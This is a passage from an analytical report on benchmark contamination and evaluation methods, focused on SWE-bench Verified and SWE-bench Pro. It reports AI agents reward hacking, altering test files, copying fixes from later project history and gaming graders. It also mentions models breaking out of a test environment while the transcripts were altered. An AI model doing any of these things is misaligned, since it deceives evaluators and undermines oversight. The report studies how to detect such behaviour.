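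Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read them all, so CAISI (2025) used AI models for the first pass. Three reviewer models receive the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution, such as the accepted fix for a bug. They also receive a marking scheme with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating on that benchmark. Each reviewer rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages, and the tool averages the ratings. CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5, so ratings of 9, 4 and 3 would be enough.

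Transcripts are the best evidence of lookup and gaming because both involve actions. Recall involves no actions, so when a model writes the correct fix without investigating the bug, it may have remembered the fix, or the bug may have been easy. The transcripts must also be trustworthy. Angulo and colleagues report that when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered. They therefore recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately.

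### Hidden tests and re-marking

A tester can catch grader gaming by rescoring the same answers with a grader that the model couldn't see or change. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents this way on difficult programming problems. It let the agents see and edit most of the tests for each problem but held back 30%, up to a maximum of ten. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may have been written to fit the visible ones.

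On the 145 problems with sound tests, this method flagged nine programs across the three agents. Two were clear reward hacks, and three used rough shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly on a large one. The hidden tests missed three shortcuts because the hidden cases were too similar to the visible ones. In another case, an agent altered a test file, but its program still passed the hidden tests.

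If the program in that last case really worked, the tampering didn't raise its score. But Gabor and colleagues wanted to detect reward hacking itself, and they found an AI judge much more useful for this than hidden tests. They checked 27 flagged or doubtful cases by hand and assumed most unflagged programs were honest, so they can't say how many hacks all the methods missed.

People can re-mark answers that a program can't easily check, and they can also correct a program's mistake when it rejects a right answer. Zhang and colleagues' automatic grader took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it could fail a correct answer in an unusual format. When people extracted the badly formatted answers for some of the models, the findings hardly changed, so grading errors didn't explain the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k.

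Re-marking can't catch recall or lookup, since the answers they produce are correct.

### A larger test set

If the leading models have similar scores, adding items can show whether the test was too small to separate them. Using the full number of items in the standard-error formula given earlier, it takes about 1,900 items to distinguish a model that scores 97% from one that scores 98%. If several models are still indistinguishable on a set that size and all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated rather than too small.

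Adding items to a benchmark doesn't remove the score inflation caused by leaked items. If 10% of the benchmark has leaked and the new items come from the same public source, about 10% of the larger benchmark will have leaked too.

### Combining old and new items with open and sealed runs

Changing the items and the access separately can leave a tester unsure which one mattered, but changing both in the same experiment can separate recall from lookup. Suppose a tester has 500 old coding items and 500 new ones of matched difficulty, whose solutions are not online. A model takes both sets twice, once with web access and project history and once without. The numbers are invented:

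| | Open | Sealed | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old items | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| New items | 74% | 72% | 2 points |
| Gain from item age | 14 points | 4 points | |

Access adds 12 points on the old items and 2 points on the new items, where there are no solutions to find. Those 2 points probably come from documentation and other legitimate help. If such help adds as much on the old items, looking up solutions accounts for about 10 of the 12 points.

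In the sealed runs, the model scores 4 points higher on the old items than on the new ones. Lookup can't explain this, so the most likely cause is recall from training. But the old items may also be slightly easier, or the gap may be due to chance. With 500 items in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to +9 points, and the tester would need about 920 items in each set for a 4-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect of access is more certain because it is larger and both runs use the same items.

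The score falls 16 points in total, from 88% to 72%. A tester who only replaced the old items, without sealing anything, would have seen a 14-point fall. Attributing all 14 points to memorised answers would have overstated their effect more than threefold, because most of those points came from solutions the model could find online.

The cleanest estimate of the model's ability is 72%, from the sealed run on new items, although this excludes any legitimate use of online help. The estimate could still be too high, because the same grader scored all four runs and the model could have gamed it each time. To check, the tester would have to re-mark the 360 passes in the sealed run. If 15 of them depended on a gap in the tests, and the model fails those items once the gap is closed, the estimate falls to 69%.

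These figures can't show whether the benchmark is saturated, because they describe only one model. Suppose the tester repeats the experiment with four more models, and all five score between 86% and 89% on the old items with access, but between 61% and 80% on new items in a sealed environment. The models looked alike because they could all reach the same answers, and the tester can separate them without writing harder items. If all five had scored about 98% in all four conditions, and re-marking had changed nothing, the tester would need harder items to separate them.

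### Choosing a remedy

Each problem needs a different repair. A benchmark that models have mastered needs harder items or a new task, and one that is merely too small needs more items. If models have memorised the answers, the benchmark needs new items. If they look the answers up, it needs a sealed environment, and if they game the grader, it needs one they can't influence. The wrong repair can be expensive. If 500 new problems are commissioned to replace a set that models have mastered, the models will pass those too if they are only as hard as the old ones.

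Keeping the new items private keeps them useful for longer, but it also makes the results harder to trust. A company that runs a secret benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders can't check whether the test favours them. Truong and colleagues propose following the example of the SAT, the American university entrance test, by keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They acknowledge that secrecy is harder to maintain for AI, because a person remembers little of an exam, while testing a commercial model means sending every question in full to its developer's servers. Publishing the design also doesn't help outsiders find wrong answers in a private answer key, and such errors were a serious problem for FrontierMath.

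Publishing the procedure that generates the items avoids part of this dilemma, because anyone can produce a new set and check how it was made. Angulo and colleagues note that this protects against leaked items, outdated cutoffs and over-familiar patterns, but it doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during a run.

### What published reports leave out

To decide which explanation fits a published score, a reader needs to know what the model could access during the test, how many attempts it had and what the testers did about leaks. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 documents (12 reports by developers on their own models, 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party evaluations) and found that these facts were usually missing. Two outside coders examined the first capability score in each document, so that a long report wouldn't be judged by its best-described test.

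| What the document reports | Fully | At least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Controls against leaked items | 5% | 21% |
| Controls against training on the items' sources | 0% | 11% |
| Training cutoff compared with the dates of the items | 8% | 16% |
| Controls against answer lookup, where it was possible | 5% | 38% |
| Harness, attempts and effort allowed | 13% | 92% |

No document covered all five types of contamination. The 5% for leaked items is two of 38 documents, and the 5% for lookup is one of 21. The developers' reports disclosed the least, perhaps because each covers dozens of tests in limited space.

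The exact percentages are uncertain because the coders often disagreed. Their median agreement on individual questions was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers settled the disputes. But even if every partial description counted as a full one, about four in five documents would report no controls against leaked items.

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every score, on which testers can answer "unknown" if they give a reason. That may be the only honest answer an outsider can give about leaks in training. It is harder to justify for lookup, because the people who ran the test can read the transcripts.

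## How much did each cause contribute to scores on SWE-bench Verified?

Critics have blamed saturation, contamination and reward hacking for high scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. Models from three companies could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions, and models rarely gamed the grader successfully in the logs that CAISI searched. The top score is now higher than faulty tests should allow, which is the hardest result to explain.

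### How a fixed bug becomes a task

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change, but not the programmers' solution, called the reference fix here, or the tests.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a solution must pass every test in two groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in place, so they check whether the model resolved the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they catch solutions that break something else.

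The programmers wrote these tests to check their own change, so a different but equally good change may fail them. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user complains that a function ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the programmers settled on in a later discussion. A model given only the complaint has almost no chance of producing that wording.

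To remove flawed tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. If any of the three reported a serious problem, OpenAI dropped the task. The developers marked 38.3% of the tasks as too vaguely described and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total, which left about 540, and chose the final 500 from those. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

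When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible ones. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because they all came from public projects.

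### The history flaw and the plateau

In 2025, people reading the records of test runs noticed that some agents could see changes made to a project after the bug report, including the fix. One agent, working on an old version of the testing tool pytest, found that later versions had fixed the bug. The agent then applied the same change. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to hide this later history, but their code left some of it accessible.

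The maintainers repaired the test environments and said the flaw had affected only a tiny fraction of runs. That estimate was uncertain, because they had made only a quick search at that point and had no automatic way to check old runs. But it agrees with CAISI's findings on this benchmark. CAISI found copied solutions in at least 0.1% of runs and grader gaming in 0.2%.

Agents may still turn to GitHub when the local history is gone. Adams and colleagues show one failed attempt on a SWE-bench Verified task from the web framework Django.

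The best reported score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, a gain of about 30 tasks. The leading models also had nearly equal scores. Anthropic lists its own Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%. On 23 February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

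The benchmark looked saturated when scores plateaued at 81%, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials, and by June it had reached 95.5% with Claude Mythos 5. In hindsight, the plateau was stagnation, which a new generation of models ended. Even in June, the benchmark was not saturated under the strict definition. With all 500 tasks in the standard-error formula, the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview has an R of about 1.1, so their scores are statistically indistinguishable. But the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 88.6%, has an R of about 4.1, which is large enough to distinguish them.

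The harness can also affect these scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, results improved significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its scaffold and test environments and changed its limits on how much text a model could process.

### OpenAI's audit of the difficult tasks

Before withdrawing its support, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks:

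| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A test is too narrow if solutions must be written in one particular way to pass it. For instance, one task from the code checker pylint is to produce diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't mentioned in the task description. A working solution that uses a different function name fails before the tests can run.

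A test is too wide if it checks for work that the task description didn't request. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three separate issues, but the task description covers only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. Faulty tests reject correct work, which makes a task hard to solve consistently, so faulty tasks are probably more common among these 138 than among the other 362. By itself, this part of the audit suggests that SWE-bench Verified scores were too low.

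### The evidence of exposure

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django setting called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a setting of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and its solution included the setting.

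This is good evidence that information from training can help a model pass a faulty task. It isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 had memorised the benchmark, because the setting is in Django's public release notes and many Django programmers would know about it. In Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy, learning the setting from those notes would be derivative contamination, which comes from a task's sources. OpenAI describes only this one of the 31 cases. If exposure explained all 31 passes, it would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

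OpenAI tested for exposure directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference fix and tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed, and another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away.

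All three models produced exact details of some tasks, but OpenAI's three main examples are not equally strong:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It returned the description and the reference fix, including the exact new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. It is very hard to explain this without exposure.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a description and returned the two lines of code that the fix had added to Django's login function. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines in the wrong place. The real fix first checks whether the username was supplied under another name, such as an email address, and gives up only if there is none. The recalled version gives up before checking, so it would reject some valid logins.
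- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. These are the lines that the fix deleted, so they were in the old code, which every model can read during the test. The quotation proves that the model remembered Astropy's code, but it gives little sign that it knew the solution.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of exposure. It also ran the probe on models without extended reasoning, so the results don't directly describe the systems with the highest scores. The probe shows exposure for at least a few tasks but doesn't measure how many passes depended on it.

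### A ceiling of 83.6%

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the maximum score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. That would explain why progress had slowed at 81%, because a model at that level would have only about 13 sound tasks left to solve.

OpenAI's results show that the real ceiling was higher. The 31 "almost impossible" tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were presumably among the 82, and adding them to the 418 gives a maximum of at least 89.8%. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded that too, with 93.9%, or an average of 469.5 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 51 or 52 of the faulty tasks, about 63% of them. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 59 or 60. These are minimums because they assume that the models passed all 418 other tasks.

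The jump surprised people who followed the benchmark. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one commenter converted scores into the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and got about 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method, because the benchmark seemed to top out well below 100% and the results could be "really anything" without a known ceiling.

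### How did a model pass the faulty tasks?

There are at least four ways to explain those 51 or more passes, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Recall from training | Names or comments from the reference fix that neither the issue nor the old code suggests, with no search |
| Answer lookup | A search of later history or the web, and fewer passes in a sealed environment |
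| Guessing the expected convention | Passes that come and go between runs, with other sensible names in the failed attempts |
| Faults less serious than the audit judged | Passes by several models, with solutions unlike the reference fix |

Anthropic has published the most relevant evidence on recall. An AI auditor compared every solution with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. The auditor looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic also checked for copied comments. It treated a whole task as suspect if either check flagged any attempt by any of the compared models.

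The screen found some signs of memorisation. In one case, the model developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference fix and reproduced the exact helper functions from it. The model could apparently solve the problem without remembering the fix, but if the tests were too narrow, switching to the remembered function names could still have turned a fail into a pass.

At Anthropic's main setting, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each benchmark it covered, which would be 40 to 75 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview's pass rate was roughly the same with or without the suspect tasks. If the screen removed 40 tasks, the model failed only about 28 of the remaining 460. At least 42 of those 460 would be faulty, so the model must have passed at least 14 faulty tasks with no visible sign of memorisation. If the screen removed 75 tasks,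 they could include nearly all the faulty ones, and memorisation could explain almost every pass on a faulty task. Comparing the list of suspect tasks with OpenAI's list of faulty ones would narrow this down by showing how many faulty tasks the screen removed.

Even with that comparison, recall would be hard to distinguish from a good guess. Every solution to the pylint task has to contain a function called "get_annotation", so a correct guess would resemble the reference fix as much as a remembered solution would. OpenAI concedes that some models might think of creating such a function, and the name is easier to guess because pylint already has a neighbouring function called "get_visibility". Guessing probably explains some of the passes. If it explained all of them, a good programmer could pass about 63% of the faulty tasks by guessing, and the tasks would not be nearly impossible.

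There is less evidence about lookup. Cursor's sealed reruns, described earlier, covered SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual but not Verified. CAISI's low rates on Verified came from older models, so they are weak evidence about Mythos Preview.

The faults may also be less serious than the audit suggests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 31 AI solutions, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found only one task (3.7%) on which the tests had rejected a valid solution. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

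This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit as much as it seems to. OpenAI's reviewers checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged solutions that models had written. A solution can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the reference fixes, which the projects had adopted, so they may also have rejected some AI solutions that worked. And METR's sample wasn't limited to the difficult tasks where OpenAI found the faults.

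The grader also passes some incorrect solutions. METR had project maintainers review AI solutions that passed the tests. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, they would have rejected about half. Many rejections were for poor style, but some solutions broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Solutions that pass without fixing the problem inflate the score even when there is no contamination or gaming.

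The most useful missing record is the list of faulty tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks. With the list, anyone with a model's results could count its passes on faulty tasks and read the transcripts. A tester could also add the missing requirements to the task descriptions, for example by telling every model to name the function "get_annotation". If older models then caught up with a newer one on those tasks, the newer model's advantage would have come mostly from knowing or guessing the requirements rather than from better programming.

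### Do the gains "increasingly" reflect exposure?

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly" come from a model's exposure to the benchmark during training. To support the claim of a trend, OpenAI would need to estimate how many points exposure added to earlier models and to later ones, and the audit contains neither estimate.

OpenAI's figures don't show how much exposure contributed to the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. If GPT-5.2 passed all 31 of its "almost impossible" tasks through exposure, the contribution depends on how many of the same tasks an earlier model had passed in the same way. If the earlier model had passed 25, exposure would account for only 6 of the additional passes, or 1.2 points. If it had passed none, exposure would account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise.

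The claim is at least plausible because, as models run out of sound tasks to solve, further gains have to come from faulty ones, where information from training is most useful. Mythos Preview passed about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had passed no faulty tasks, at least 51 of those 65 would have to be faulty. If it had passed 31 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, the minimum falls to about 20. But a gain on a faulty task comes from exposure only if the model passed it using something it had seen in training.

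Anthropic's memorisation screen comes closest to a direct test. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on the full benchmark, and removing the suspect tasks reduced that lead by at most 3.5 points. This suggests that visible memorisation explains no more than about a quarter of the improvement. The estimate could be too low because the screen may miss cases where a model remembers a requirement but writes its own code. Memorisation by both models would also partly cancel out in the comparison. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it also found similar gains on private benchmarks, which would be surprising if memorisation were the main cause.

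Anthropic also noticed that the older models did worse on the suspect tasks than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks. So exposure probably contributed to the rise from 80.8% to 93.9%, but OpenAI's claim that improvements no longer reflect meaningful progress in programming goes well beyond what its audit measured.

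### Was SWE-bench Pro a cleaner replacement?

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same kind of probe had found fewer and less serious cases of exposure there. No model reproduced a complete reference fix. Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, had also tried to avoid the older benchmark's faults by having people add missing details to the task descriptions and check the tests. Models initially scored much lower on the new tasks, and the best one passed 23.3%.

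Eight months later, the top score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, which Mythos 5 achieved in Anthropic's June 2026 comparison. Progress was fast, but the benchmark wasn't saturated, because it still clearly separated the leading models. In the same comparison, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

SWE-bench Pro was contaminated too. Anthropic's screen found signs of memorisation in it, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's score in April. Anthropic described the benchmark as having "no public ground-truth leakage" in April, but changed this to "reduced public ground-truth leakage" in June.

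SWE-bench Pro did not prevent answer lookup either, which raised one model's score by up to about 14 points in Cursor's audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The grading also had problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. It retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

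As with SWE-bench Verified, some of the tasks counted as broken can still be passed. Some have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass. The agents counted about 170 other broken tasks, and the engineers about 180, with faults that could cause a correct solution to fail. If nobody could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be between 75% and 77%, but Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

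Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called Deep SWE, audited SWE-bench Pro's graders and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If the second figure means that the graders reject 25% of correct solutions, even a perfect programmer would score only about 75%, so that rate can't apply to a model that scores 80.3%. If the figures mean that 8% of passes and 25% of rejections are wrong, the two errors nearly cancel for that model, and it would have solved about 79% of the tasks. At the same error rates, a model that scores 50% would have solved about 58%, so the published scores would make the weaker model look further behind than it is.
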